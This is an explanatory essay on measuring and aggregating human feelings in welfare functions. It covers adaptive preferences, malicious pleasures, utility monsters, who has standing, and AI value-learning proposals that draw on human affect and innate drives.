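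Recovery may look more complete when researchers measure momentary feelings. In 2005, Jason Riis and colleagues asked 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people several times a day for a week how they felt. The two groups' moods were similar, although healthy people expected dialysis to make them much less happy.

If someone's happiness rating recovers after a drop, her feelings may have recovered, or she may have started using "very happy" for a weaker feeling. In the second case, her ratings need to be calibrated. But some philosophers argue that even an accurate rating of real contentment can be bad evidence of how well someone's life is going.

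In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster asks why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a good society if a lack of options has shaped those wants. Economists and philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. Amartya Sen makes a similar argument about feelings. People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, because constant grief would make it hard to carry on, and a welfare function based on happiness would understate what they lack.

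Sen cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Among widowers, 48.5 percent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of widows, whom Sen considered an especially deprived group. This is evidence that people can get used to poor health, or at least stop complaining about it. We can't tell from the survey how the widows felt, because they may have been suffering without saying so.

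Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who had no reliable clean water and weren't angry about it until a government programme taught them about their situation. She argues that we should judge how people are doing partly by a list of things everyone should be able to have or do, including bodily health.

Critics reply that it is disrespectful to tell contented people that their contentment doesn't count. Everyone adapts to some extent. A man who once wanted to be an astronaut and now loves teaching has also come to like what he could get, but we don't discount his happiness. To decide which adaptations to discount, we must already have a view about which circumstances are bad. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes made this point about disability in 2009. If people dismiss a disabled woman's satisfaction with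 her life because they assume that disability is bad for her, they can't then use the argument from adaptive preferences to show that disability is bad for her.

Sen and Nussbaum can answer that they want to give people options they are free to refuse. Offering people clean water, for example, doesn't insult them. This is a good defence of policies that expand people's choices, but it doesn't justify lowering a contented woman's rating from 7 to 4 in a welfare function. Lowering it could even harm her, because if her contentment counts for less, a policy that destroys it will seem less harmful.

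A hedonist can explain much of what is wrong with these women's situation by taking more feelings into account. Dirty water causes painful illnesses and kills children, and the women would probably feel better with clean water, however well they have adapted. But if the women have adapted completely and nobody would feel any better, the hedonist has to say that they are missing nothing.

He might appeal to how the women felt once they understood their situation. But their anger, as a feeling, counts against the government's programme, at least until the water arrives. To treat it as a sign that their earlier calm was a mistake, he must hold that informed feelings are more trustworthy than uninformed ones. That standard may be right, but it concerns what people know, and being well informed didn't make the women's anger any more or less unpleasant.

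### Malicious pleasures

Bentham accepted that even the pleasure of malice is good while it lasts. Rawlette agrees, and thinks that if a torturer's pleasure feels as good as someone else's pleasure in nursing an injured bird, the two are equally good in themselves. The torturer's pleasure is so bad overall because the disposition behind it leads to terrible suffering.

Suppose a crowd watches a man being tortured. He loses 100 points and each spectator gains 1. If watching also makes each spectator cause an average of h points of harm later, the total is

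n(1 − h) − 100

where n is the number of spectators. If h is 0.5, the total is positive for any crowd larger than 200. So Rawlette's reply works for crowds of every size only if h is at least 1. It might be, since people who enjoy cruelty are dangerous and others will fear them. But many people would say that torturing him for the crowd's pleasure is wrong without needing to know h.

Harsanyi wanted to add up everyone's preferences, except those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, so it need not count preferences that come from the hostile part of a person's character. In a 1986 essay, Robert Goodin called this kind of exclusion "laundering" preferences. Laundering removes some preferences before anyone adds them up, whereas rights limit what people may do regardless of the total. One of his arguments is that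 if we count preferences out of respect for people, that same respect gives us a reason not to count a wish to humiliate someone.

To launder feelings instead of preferences, we could give each moment a factor s, which is 0 for the feelings we exclude and 1 for the rest:

W = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ sᵢₜ(aᵢ + bᵢrᵢₜ)

If the torturer and the woman nursing the bird both feel like an 8, and we set s to 0 for him and 1 for her, then s must depend on what their pleasures are about or why they have them, because the pleasures feel equally good. The same is true if we discount one woman's contentment because she had no other options, but count another's equally pleasant contentment in full. Correcting a faulty memory is different because it changes the rating r to match the feeling and leaves s alone.

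Laundering has its own problems. We would have to decide whether to exclude a football fan's delight when a rival team loses, or a victim's satisfaction when her attacker goes to prison. Envy is usually painful, so excluding envious feelings would mean ignoring the envious person's misery. If we excluded only malicious pleasures and kept malicious pains, we would need to explain why hostility is a reason to exclude pleasures but not pains.

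A hedonist would still need a filter even if he counted everyone's disgust at the spectators. Enough disgust would make the total come out against the torture, but the result would then depend on how many people knew and cared. Disgust at a harmless minority's way of life would also count in the same way, and the hedonist would need a filter to exclude it.

The hedonist can instead refuse to filter feelings and count them all at full strength, whatever caused them. This position is consistent, and Hanson's argument gives it some support if intuitions about cases are as unreliable as Hanson suspects. But the hedonist must then say that the crowd's enjoyment counts in favour of the torture, and that our conviction that it doesn't is an error. Like ours, his conviction that only feelings matter is not itself a feeling of pleasure or pain, so he needs a reason to trust it more than ours.

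## Whose experiences count, and for how much

Suppose Chi is in hospital when the town asks residents to rate the park and the festival. The park wins 13 to 10 on the ratings the town collects, but the festival would have won 18 to 16 if Chi's ratings had been included.

Chi has standing, and her weight w is 1, like everyone else's, but she is left out of the calculation because the town has no rating r for her. The town could also exclude her on purpose by setting her w to 0, or collect her ratings and count them at half strength. The park would still win in either case, but anyone who objected would have to make an ethical argument, whereas now they only need to collect her ratings at the hospital.

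Filling in Chi's missing answers with the average of the others' cannot change the ranking, because it multiplies both totals by the same number. Chi would get 6.5 for the park and 5 for the festival, and the park would win by 19.5 to 15. For Chi to influence the ranking, the town needs evidence about her in particular, even if it is rough.

### What "everybody to count for one" leaves open

The dictum that Mill attributed to Bentham rules out giving a Brahmin ten times an untouchable's weight because of caste. But the Brahmin in Robbins's story claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness, which is a claim about b. If he were right, his pleasures would add ten times as much to the total even with every weight w set to 1.

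Utilitarians usually want equal feelings to count equally, so they have to accept that people who feel more will affect the total more. Someone might instead read the dictum as requiring that each person have equal influence, which something like the zero-one rule would give them.

Longer lives also count for more, because W gives every hour equal weight. If two women both feel a steady 2 points above neutral, and one lives to 90 and the other to 30, the first adds three times as much to W.

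### People who cannot report their feelings

Newborns and many people with advanced dementia can't rate their feelings on a ten-point scale, so researchers have to rely on how they behave or how their bodies respond.

Van der Steen, Westzaan and colleagues (2021), in *Probable Pain on the Pain Assessment in Impaired Cognition (PAIC15) Instrument*, tested a scale for which an observer watches someone for three minutes and scores each of 15 signs of pain, such as groaning, from 0 to 3. Doctors in training and other staff used it on 238 people with dementia in Dutch nursing homes. The scores correlated well with those from an older observers' scale (0.72), but hardly at all with the residents' own reports of how much pain they felt (0.09, and 0.06 about two months later).

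In the first round, 197 residents could say whether they were in pain. At the cut-off the researchers recommend for screening, the scale identified 33 of the 48 who said they were in pain, but also flagged 76 of the 149 who said they weren't.

The agreement between the two observer scales is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scales look for some of the same signs and the observer completed one straight after the other. The disagreement with the residents' answers is also hard to interpret, because some residents may have answered unreliably and most reported no pain, which left little variation for the scale to match. Van der Steen and colleagues mention another study in which observers' scores and self-reports agreed much better when patients were moving than at rest. Researchers also can't check the scale against self-reports from the people who need it most, because those people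 can't give any.

Some people who lose speech can still report what they feel. *Problems of video-based pain detection in patients with dementia* warns that self-reports may stop being valid in moderate to severe dementia. But van der Steen and colleagues cite a study in which 61 percent of hospital patients with severe dementia could use at least one of a verbal scale, a visual scale and a scale of drawn faces. A survey that accepts only spoken answers would exclude some people who could answer by pointing.

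Researchers can record electrical activity in newborns' brains through sensors on the scalp. Aspbury, Mansfield and colleagues (2024) tested a measure of the brain's response to a heel lance, the small cut that staff make to draw blood, in *Establishing a standardised approach for the measurement of neonatal noxious-evoked brain activity*. A value of 1 is meant to be the average response of a baby born at term. The measure can detect that something harmful has happened, since the real lance produced a larger response than a painless imitation, by 0.88 among 60 babies in London and 0.31 among 31 in Exeter.

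It is much less clear that the measure can show how much a baby suffers. The average response to the real lance was 1.33 in London and 0.92 in Exeter, and neither met the researchers' standard for equivalence to 1. If we treated these numbers as amounts of pain, we'd conclude that the same cut hurts about 45% more in London than in Exeter. Aspbury and colleagues suggest that the two hospitals' equipment may differ, or that they tested too few babies. They also warn that the measure is not direct evidence of pain.

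Whether a treatment appears to work can depend on the measure used. *Improving the treatment of infant pain* describes a review of 74 studies that suggests sugar relieves babies' pain during short procedures. But in a randomised trial, sugar changed neither the brain's response to a heel lance nor the reflex that pulls the foot away. Sugar may calm babies without relieving their pain, or it may make the pain less unpleasant in a way these two measures don't detect.

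Even a rough measure can be useful for deciding whom to help. According to *Pain in dementia*, nursing homes managed pain better as soon as staff began any systematic assessment. A welfare function also has to convert a score out of 45 to the scale that Ana and Ben use, and it has to include pleasure. But all 15 signs on the observers' scale are signs of distress, so a resident who scores 0 might feel nothing much or might be enjoying the music. If the scale were the only evidence of how residents felt, residents could lower the total but never raise it, and a town trying to maximise the total would have no reason to pay for the music.

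### Future people and animals

Nobody can observe or scan people who don't exist yet. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, says that present people may have to answer on their behalf. But today's choices affect what future people will enjoy. Suppose children who grow up with the park will rate it 8 and the festival 4, while children who grow up with the festival will reverse those ratings. Someone answering for these children can't know which they will prefer until the town has chosen.

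A hedonist can compare what each group of children would feel, which is 8 in both cases. This avoids the circle, but it also lets the town raise the total by bringing up children who are easy to please. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum points out that people could change a society's combined values by changing who belongs to it, through fertility policy or even genocide. A welfare function based on feelings would at least count the victims' suffering and lost happiness. But if it used an average, killing people less happy than average could still raise the result.

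Future people could easily outnumber everyone alive today. If a thousand future residents would each feel 0.01 points better with the park, counting them would add 10 points to its total and reverse the festival's two-point lead.

One could give future feelings less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a point of pleasure in a hundred years counts for less than a hundredth of a point today. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount later gains and losses. The studies' estimates ranged from −6 percent a year to infinity. At −6 percent, a point in a hundred years would count for almost 500 points today, and at an infinite rate it would count for nothing. Even if the studies agreed, people's impatience about their own money would be a poor reason to discount other people's pain.

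If feelings count because of how they feel, there is no evident reason to count only human ones. Edgeworth's pure utilitarian would maximise the happiness of every sentient being, and Bentham thought that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Anyone who gives a pig's pain a lower weight w than an equal human pain needs a reason other than the pain itself. Deciding which pains are equal is much harder. Baum notes that research on whether fish are sentient is inconclusive, and that we don't know what it is like to be a cow, so inferring a cow's values from its behaviour or brain requires sweeping assumptions.

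### The utility monster

Even if we could measure everyone's feelings perfectly, Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, adding them up would give the wrong answer if there were a utility monster, a being that gains enormously more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Maximising the total would seem to require everyone to sacrifice themselves to it. Chappell, in *Negative Utility Monsters*, separates this objection from the more familiar complaints that utilitarianism demands too much and ignores rights. The remaining objection is that one individual's interests shouldn't outweigh everyone else's.

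Derek Parfit replied that such a being is "a deep impossibility" and that we can't imagine its life even dimly. Chappell suggests that people picture a creature only somewhat happier than themselves, and rightly judge that feeding everyone to it would be a terrible waste. Stroppa, in *The Monstrous Conclusion*, answers that we only need to understand the claim that no amount of the monster's happiness would be enough, and that we can do this without imagining that happiness.

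If we simply add up pleasure, a utility monster could also be a creature with ordinary pleasant hours and an extremely long life, like the oyster that Crisp compared with Haydn. Chappell denies that extra years keep adding as much to a life, because people can complete the projects that matter most to them within a normal lifespan. He thinks it would be irrational to give up fifty more good years for a gamble with equal chances of a hundred more and instant death. But a hedonist who adds up moments can't call the gamble irrational, because it has the same expected total as the certain fifty years.

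Chappell's main reply replaces the utility monster with a being that can't die and is in torment at every moment. Any resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this being a year of agony. Like Parfit, Chappell thinks there is no plausible limit on how bad suffering can be in total. If nobody yet owns the resources, he finds it very plausible that the sufferer should get all of them. He is less sure when other people would have to give up what they have and die sooner, but he still finds the utilitarian answer defensible.

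This is a good reply to the claim that one individual can never outweigh everyone else, but it doesn't show that we should make the same sacrifices for a being that is already blissful.

### Sum, priority and maximin

The priority view, which holds that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, could explain why we react differently to the two monsters. Maximin goes further: the town would choose whichever option leaves the worst-off person as well off as possible. A third way to resist the blissful monster is to cap the intensity the town counts for each feeling before adding them up.

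Suppose the town can help Chi only by lowering Ana and Ben from 5 to 0. In this example, the priority rule counts points below 0 in full, points from 0 to 10 at half their value, and points above 10 at a tenth. The capped sum treats anything above 10 as 10 and anything below −10 as −10.

| Change for Chi | Sum | Priority | Maximin | Capped sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 40 | Help Chi | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
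| From −50 to −20 | Help Chi | Help Chi | Help Chi | Refuse |
| From −50 to −49 | Refuse | Refuse | Help Chi | Refuse |

The cap stops a blissful Chi from taking everything, but it also leaves her worst suffering uncounted. Capping only the top of the scale would solve this. Maximin makes Ana and Ben give up ten points between them to spare Chi one, and it would do the same with a million people like Ana and Ben. A steep enough priority rule has the same problem. If it counted each point below 0 as more than five full points, it too would help Chi in the last row. Chappell notes that Theron Pummer calls such a sufferer the "Priority Monster".

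Some people have the intuition that help should be shared even when all of these rules would give it to one person. In a case that Chappell discusses, one person is at −220 and nine are at −200. The town has ten units of help, each of which can raise the first person by 2 points or one of the others by 1. Summing, priority and maximin all give every unit to the first person, which brings all ten people to −200. Sharing the help would give each person one unit, leaving the first at −218 and the others at −199. Chappell thinks this would be unfair to the person with the greatest need.

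Stroppa presents a version of the problem in which nobody has to sacrifice anything. Many theories imply that for any population, there is a better one with only a single individual. This follows if we add up welfare, and even more easily if we average it, because one person with a welfare of 81 then ranks above a hundred billion people at 80.

To avoid this, Stroppa proposes a limit on how much any one individual's welfare can matter. For example, the first ten points above neutral might count as 10, the next ten as 5, the next ten as 2.5 and so on, so that no life counts for as much as 20. A large enough population can then always outweigh one monster. But further gains to someone already at 50 can never count for more than 0.625 in total, so raising someone else from 0 to 1 would matter more than any benefit to her, however great. Stroppa thinks this kind of drawback is worth accepting,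 because less extreme versions of priority have a milder form of it and don't rule out the monster.

In practice, the town would hear someone say she is at −50 without knowing whether it is true. Summing and maximin both reward people for exaggerating their suffering, and priority can reward them more than summing does.

### People missing from the evidence

A welfare function for millions of people has to rely on samples. If a group makes up a fraction p of the population and q of the sample, averaging the answers gives each of its members an effective weight of q/p, whatever the official weights are.

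In 2010, Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan reported that 96 percent of the data behind psychologists' conclusions came from people in WEIRD (broadly, rich Western) countries. A follow-up a decade later found that the figure was 94 percent, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Helping Scientists Take Their Research Global*.

Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026), in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, examined 1,293 samples from articles that five British psychology journals published between 2021 and 2023. They found that 67.6 percent were from Western countries and 1.2 percent from Africa, while 13.1 percent had no stated country. The Western share is about 78 percent if we leave out samples from unstated countries and large existing datasets. Petrutiu and colleagues also counted a study of several countries as a separate sample for each one, which makes the research look more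 diverse than a count of studies would. Their results therefore don't show that the Western share has fallen from 96 percent.

Martingano, Trivedi-Bateman and Gauger (2026) found that 59 percent of samples in 2024 research from six leading psychology journals were from the United States, a share that continues to decline. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population. If each sample were a vote on how the world should be, and equal representation gave everyone a weight of 1, Americans would have an average weight of about 14 and everyone else about 0.4.

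A skewed sample does harm mainly by giving a welfare function the wrong parameters θ, rather than by giving the people sampled more weight. The skew does no harm where people everywhere react alike. But people differ across cultures in the feelings they want and the events that please them, so parameters estimated from American students may predict other people's feelings badly.

Researchers can correct for a skewed sample by weighting each group's answers by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. To do this, they need to know which group each respondent belongs to. Papers in the British journals gave information about income or social class for 26.5 percent of samples, and about race for 36.7 percent. Weighting also can't correct for a group that is missing from the sample entirely.

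### Who decides who is included

Baum raises these problems for AI systems designed to follow the combined ethical views of a society. He argues that before such a system starts, its designers must settle who has standing, how to measure their views, and how to combine them. They can't leave the question of standing to the system, because before any vote on it, someone must decide who can vote. As Baum points out, women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

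One of his examples is a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to drive. This gives standing to the passengers but not to the people who live with the pollution. The result also depends on how the car measures a passenger's values. For an environmentalist who drives fast, the car will speed if it learns from her driving and save energy if it asks her how she ought to drive.

Baum uses "standing" to mean having one's ethical views included, whereas a welfare function includes feelings. A newborn can be in pain without having any ethical views, so she has standing in Baum's sense only if somebody supplies views on her behalf. A welfare function can include her pain directly if someone can measure it.

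The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a very powerful AI system should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had "grown up farther together". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "extrapolation base" for the people whose wishes this process starts from. Yudkowsky would include all of humankind because he thinks programmers don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. Bostrom warned in 2014 that the results could be bad if many people have evil preferences. Baum asks whether the base should include murderers, children, future generations and animals, and points out that designers who excluded any of them would be making that choice for everyone else.

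A human-only base might still protect animals, since a defender could reply that better-informed people would care about them and want them protected. But a pig's pain would then count only as much as people cared about it, however bad it felt to the pig.

Yudkowsky would also let a strong preference held by 10 percent of humanity outweigh a weak one held by 60 percent. This requires comparing how strongly different people want things, and it lets a few people with extremely strong wishes dominate the outcome, as a utility monster would. Baum adds that if AI systems had standing, they could outvote humans by copying themselves. Stroppa's limit wouldn't prevent this if each copy counted as a separate individual.

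In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) suggests looking for principles that are fair to people with different beliefs instead of trying to find the true moral theory, because many people would still reject that theory even if we became confident it was true. He describes three ways to find fair principles. We could look for beliefs that people around the world already share, such as support for human rights. We could ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in society or what moral views they would hold. Or we could combine people's views through voting and discussion.

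On this approach, a government shouldn't build hedonism into a powerful AI system just because hedonism is true. A hedonist can object that people might all agree on a principle that causes terrible suffering to animals, who have no part in the agreement. Gabriel says that fair principles could take animals and future generations into account, but if those principles rest on what people accept, whether animals and future generations are included depends on what people choose.

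The veil of ignorance can include people who have no vote only if the person choosing might turn out to be one of them. Suppose she has an equal chance of being Ana, Ben or Chi. She can expect a rating of about 5.3 from the park and 6 from the festival, so she picks the festival. If whoever set up the choice left Chi off the list, she can expect 6.5 from the park and 5 from the festival, so she picks the park, even though she isn't favouring anyone.

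## Proposals to teach AI systems values from human affect

The town can ask Ana, Ben and Chi about a park, but an AI system acting for them would soon face choices that nobody had asked them about. De Font-Reaulx calls predicting people's attitudes to such choices the value generalization problem. For example, he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had a chance to show this by running away from one. The more of the world a system can change, the more of these attitudes it has to predict, including attitudes to disasters that have never happened.

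Most researchers trying to teach AI systems human values start from behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function sets how much immediate reward each state or action gives. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what someone does and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

### Why behaviour is not enough

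A shopper who picks up a can of anchovies may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Knowing more about him would help, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a similar problem remains even for an observer who can predict everything a person will do.

They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour B:

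p(R) = B

The planner contains all the person's good sense and biases. The observer sees only the person's behavior, B, and any reward function, R, fits it, because some possible planner produces B whatever R is.

Suppose Ana goes to the park every Sunday. She may like parks and act sensibly, or she may hate parks and always do what is worst for her. Both explanations predict the same behavior, but an AI system would open more parks if it used the first and close them if it used the second.

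Scientists usually get rid of strange explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that states the explanation. To turn the sensible account of Ana into its opposite, we only need to reverse the sign of her rewards and have the planner seek the lowest reward instead of the highest, which adds almost nothing to the program. Some bad explanations are even shorter than the sensible one. We could say that Ana wants nothing and follows a fixed routine, or that whatever she does is exactly what she wants. The sensible explanation has to describe her biases as well as her aims. (The length of a program depends on the programming language, so this part of the argument is less rigorous than the first.)

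Acting cautiously won't protect a system that can't rule out any reward function. Whatever the system does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the greatest possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that value learning needs "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply. A common one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones and make mistakes at random. But people also make the same mistakes repeatedly, and a system using this assumption would treat those mistakes as preferences.

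Affect might provide a better assumption. If Ana smiles in the park and says she feels calm, the theory that she hates parks looks implausible. For this reason, Sennesh and Ramstead (2025) suggest in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability* that AI systems should model how people's feelings arise.

Smiles, ratings and brain scans are also observations, so someone could extend the strange theory to say that Ana smiles when she is miserable and calls her misery a 7. To reject this, we have to assume that a certain response means an experience is good for her. That is a normative assumption too, but it is easier to accept than the assumption that people act rationally. Worley makes this more modest case in a reply to a comment on *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, saying that a detailed model of the brain would let us make "smaller" normative assumptions. He is probably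 right. But even if we knew exactly how good Ana felt, we'd still have to decide how much her feelings count against her other aims.

### Reward and expected reward

In reinforcement learning, a value function assigns each state the total reward a learner can expect from then on, given how it will act. This is narrower than the sense of the term used so far. Queuing at a bakery brings little immediate reward, but its value in this sense is high because bread comes next.

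De Font-Reaulx thinks that researchers often confuse the two. If Miriam gets a flu vaccine, a program may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she only wants to avoid the flu. He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o in itself, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference that o makes to the expected value of another outcome xᵢ. Suppose Miriam values the flu at −10 and thinks that the vaccine cuts her risk from 25 to 5 percent. Her expected loss falls from 2.5 to 0.5, so the impact is 2. If the injection itself is worth −0.5, getting vaccinated is worth 1.5 to her. If she learned that she was already immune, the impact would be 0 and she would refuse the injection. A program that had recorded only that she likes vaccinations wouldn't predict her refusal.

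The formula also lets a system infer some of a person's values from their other values. De Font-Reaulx, for example, is confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because the stranger presumably wants to stay healthy.

The system still needs to know r, the things people value for their own sake. De Font-Reaulx finds it empirically implausible that these are just pleasure and the avoidance of pain, though that would make people's values fairly easy to predict. He thinks people care about things as different as free speech, burgers and the survival of the tiger. He is therefore proposing an alternative to relying on either feelings or behaviour.

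De Font-Reaulx's formula allows each person to have different values, and he doubts that statistics about other people can fill the gaps in what a system knows about one person's values. Spotify can predict which songs someone will like from what similar listeners play, but many choices depend on circumstances that nobody else has been in. The formula includes both r and people's beliefs about what leads to what. Culture could affect either, and someone's choices may not show which. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open which values a system should treat as fixed. If a man smokes because he wrongly thinks it is harmless, the system could help him smoke or act on what he would want if he knew the facts.

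### Concepts that carry feelings

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, thinks that we learn too little from preferences alone because they don't include the reasons behind them. In one experiment, children pointed to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing they would receive the other one. Three-year-olds often pointed to the tray with five. A system that learned only from the results would infer that they wanted fewer treats.

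Preferences without reasons are also hard to apply to new situations. Under American law, landowners once controlled the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of aeroplanes, Congress made the air a public highway, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed. Someone who knew only that landowners preferred unlimited control could not have worked out that a height limit would do them little harm.

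Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards. The person comes to value these situations for their own sake, and the feelings attached to the concept at least partly record its value in the reinforcement-learning sense. A person who fears snakes may start to dread zoos, then any occasion when someone might invite her to one. A reinforcement-learning program similarly passes the value of a state back to the states that lead to it. Feelings also change with the body's needs. Rats normally dislike very salty tastes, but once deprived of salt they start to want it, even before tasting it again.

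A system built on this idea would first learn what a person finds rewarding, then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. If the ranking of an unfamiliar outcome was uncertain, the system would estimate how rewarding she would find living with it, and so how she would come to value it. The map would record liking rather than wanting, a choice Sotala calls preliminary and based on intuition.

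Sotala explicitly requires a theory of values to fit people from Western and non-Western cultures, and people with and without autism. His own theory meets this requirement because it gives each person a separate map, but also partly because it rules out so little. He admits that it isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions.

Culture can change what people find rewarding. Sotala cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of temples in Orissa, India, where purity rules determine who may enter each area. Children who grow up with these rules may later find ideas about sacredness obvious. The norms children learn from their peers between about ages 9 and 15 may also come to feel permanent and self-evident. Sotala considers values learned in these ways as real as any others.

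Particular judgments aren't fixed either. When a person's intuitions conflict, she considers the case from different sides until one answer feels right, and the system would try to predict that answer. Sotala accepts that the result could depend on the order in which she thinks about different dilemmas. He also mentions evidence that less emotional people tend to give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, which his theory wouldn't have predicted. Some moral judgments may therefore depend on reasoning that a map of feelings would miss.

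### An innate core

If learning changes feelings this much, a system might do better to start with what people share before they learn anything. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and thousands of years of social and cultural history. They propose that an AI system start with the mammalian values and learn the rest by observing people. They describe a household robot that cooks the family cat because it knows that cats are nutritious but not that the family loves this one. A robot that began with some understanding of attachment would need fewer examples to learn that the family loves the cat.

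Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, list seven emotional systems that all mammals supposedly share: seeking, care, play, lust, fear, rage, and panic or grief. They also suggest a separate layer for specifically human elaborations such as gift giving and storytelling. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), which develops the same idea, calls the original division "simply one possible framing" and notes major controversies in the sciences it relies on. Sarma and colleagues also worry that many psychological findings don't hold up when other researchers repeat the experiments, and they have started collecting studies to check.

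The shared systems are a reasonable first guess that a machine could later correct, but they wouldn't settle many disputes. Two people can both have a system for play and differ greatly in how much they enjoy it, just as people may share the form of the happiness equation but not its weights. The list also includes both care and rage, so someone who wants an AI system to encourage care and restrain rage needs a reason beyond the list itself.

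Sarma and Hay hope that many cultural conflicts will turn out to be shallow. If one friend wants Indian food and another wants Italian, the first may just want something spicy and the second noodles, so a Thai restaurant would please both. A more intelligent system might find similar solutions to conflicts that look hopeless to us. But if Ana wants quiet and Chi wants loud music in the same field on the same evening, knowing their reasons may not help find a solution that satisfies both.

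They also say that some cultural values might not last in such a system, depending partly on whether those values still mattered after other problems were solved. A value could then disappear because it arose late in human history, even if people cared about it more than anything in the mammalian core.

Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* examines the innate core as a possible target for alignment, the values an AI system should try to serve. Butlin defines a person's reward function as her innate tendency to treat certain things as good or bad when she learns what to value. Food and some kinds of social contact count as good, and injury and illness as bad. Ice cream, books, sports and particular friendships aren't in the reward function, because people have to learn to value them.

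Butlin asks whether a life that scored highly would be good for the person living it. Such a life would contain plenty of food and little physical suffering, and it would contain friends if social reward requires real relationships. It would also include knowledge and achievement if, as some psychologists and computer scientists think, people find progress in learning rewarding in itself.

He gives three reasons for doubt. First, the brain generates its own reward signals, so stimulating it directly might produce a "high-reward" life. Second, nobody is sure how pleasure relates to reward. If pleasure is reward, a life in the experience machine could score very well. Third, people seem to learn values through several systems that may have different reward functions, and reinforcement learning may be a poor model of human choice. In either case, a person may have no single reward function for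 an AI system to learn.

The innate core leaves out attachments to particular people. Suppose a system could replace Ana's oldest friend with a stranger whose company she would find just as rewarding. Ana would be horrified, but if her reward function covers only companionship in general, it gives the friend and the stranger the same score. People may share an innate core largely because it contains so little of what each of them has come to love.

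### Copying human drives

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also starts from innate drives. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2025), he separates the parts of the brain that learn during a person's life from older regions, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, where evolution built in the circuits that produce rewards. One approach he considers is to give an AI system a reward function modelled on human social drives, in the hope that it would come to care about people, as humans often do.

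Giving an AI system human drives avoids having to measure everyone's values, but it doesn't guarantee good values. People with ordinary drives can grow up to be cruel, and two people with similar drives can end up with opposite politics. A designer who copied every drive would also copy envy, and leaving envy out would require some basis other than the drives themselves for choosing which parts of human nature to keep. The system would also learn from its surroundings, so it might acquire the values of whichever culture its designers exposed it to.

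*Valence & Normativity*, part of Byrnes's series on valence, raises a different problem because it describes valence as a function that gives a number to a thought in a particular person's brain. On this account, only thoughts have valence, even though things in the world can seem good or bad in themselves. This makes differences between people easy to explain, since Ana and Chi may give the thought of a festival different numbers.

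One person can also think about the same festival in several ways. To Chi, "a night of live music" might be worth 6 and "a night when the baby next door can't sleep" −3, though both descriptions are true of the same night. A system that assigned the festival one number would have to decide which thoughts to use, and it couldn't decide that from the numbers.

### Many signals and one ranking

Worley agrees that values come from valence, but thinks that the brain combines many signals to produce them. In *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, he compares a valence signal to feedback in a control system. Like a thermostat, some part of the brain has a target, and positive valence indicates that things are moving towards it. On his account, roughly, values are what it is like to compute the combined signal. This differs from Carruthers's view that valence represents a value that already exists. Worley's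 model amounts to

π(x) = α(υ₁(H(x)), υ₂(H(x)), …)

H(x) is the state of the world x as the person perceives it. Each υ is one valence signal, α combines the signals into one number, and π(x) is that number. Suppose α simply adds. If Ana's signals for the festival are 4 for the music and −2 for her sore feet, the festival gets 2. If the park's calm gets 3, she prefers the park. An AI system with its own ranking U then meets Worley's definition of alignment with her if, for every pair of states x and y,

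π(x) ≥ π(y) exactly when U(x) ≥ U(y)

The definition works for one person but not for several who disagree. If Ana ranks the park above the festival and Chi does the reverse, no U can match both. We can't solve this by adding their numbers, because the definition depends only on the order of each person's numbers.

The model also uses the world as the person perceives it. If life in an experience machine looks exactly like Ana's real life to her, the model assigns both the same π. Worley notes that the model describes a person's values at one moment, not her best or ideal values. It therefore doesn't distinguish feelings that culture has distorted from feelings that culture has merely shaped.

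In *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020), Worley calls valence his best guess about what values are. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the agenda, grants that the brain may use a single currency of this kind but denies that this is what people mean by their values. He wants AI systems to learn at the level of people's tastes, intentions and preferences.

Another commenter, Rohin Shah, doubts that we need a theory of values. He and his friends are confused about human values, but he thinks his friends are aligned well enough that making them much more intelligent would probably be fine. He also finds it easier to predict people by studying them than by studying how they evolved, so looking further back for the source of values may make the problem harder.

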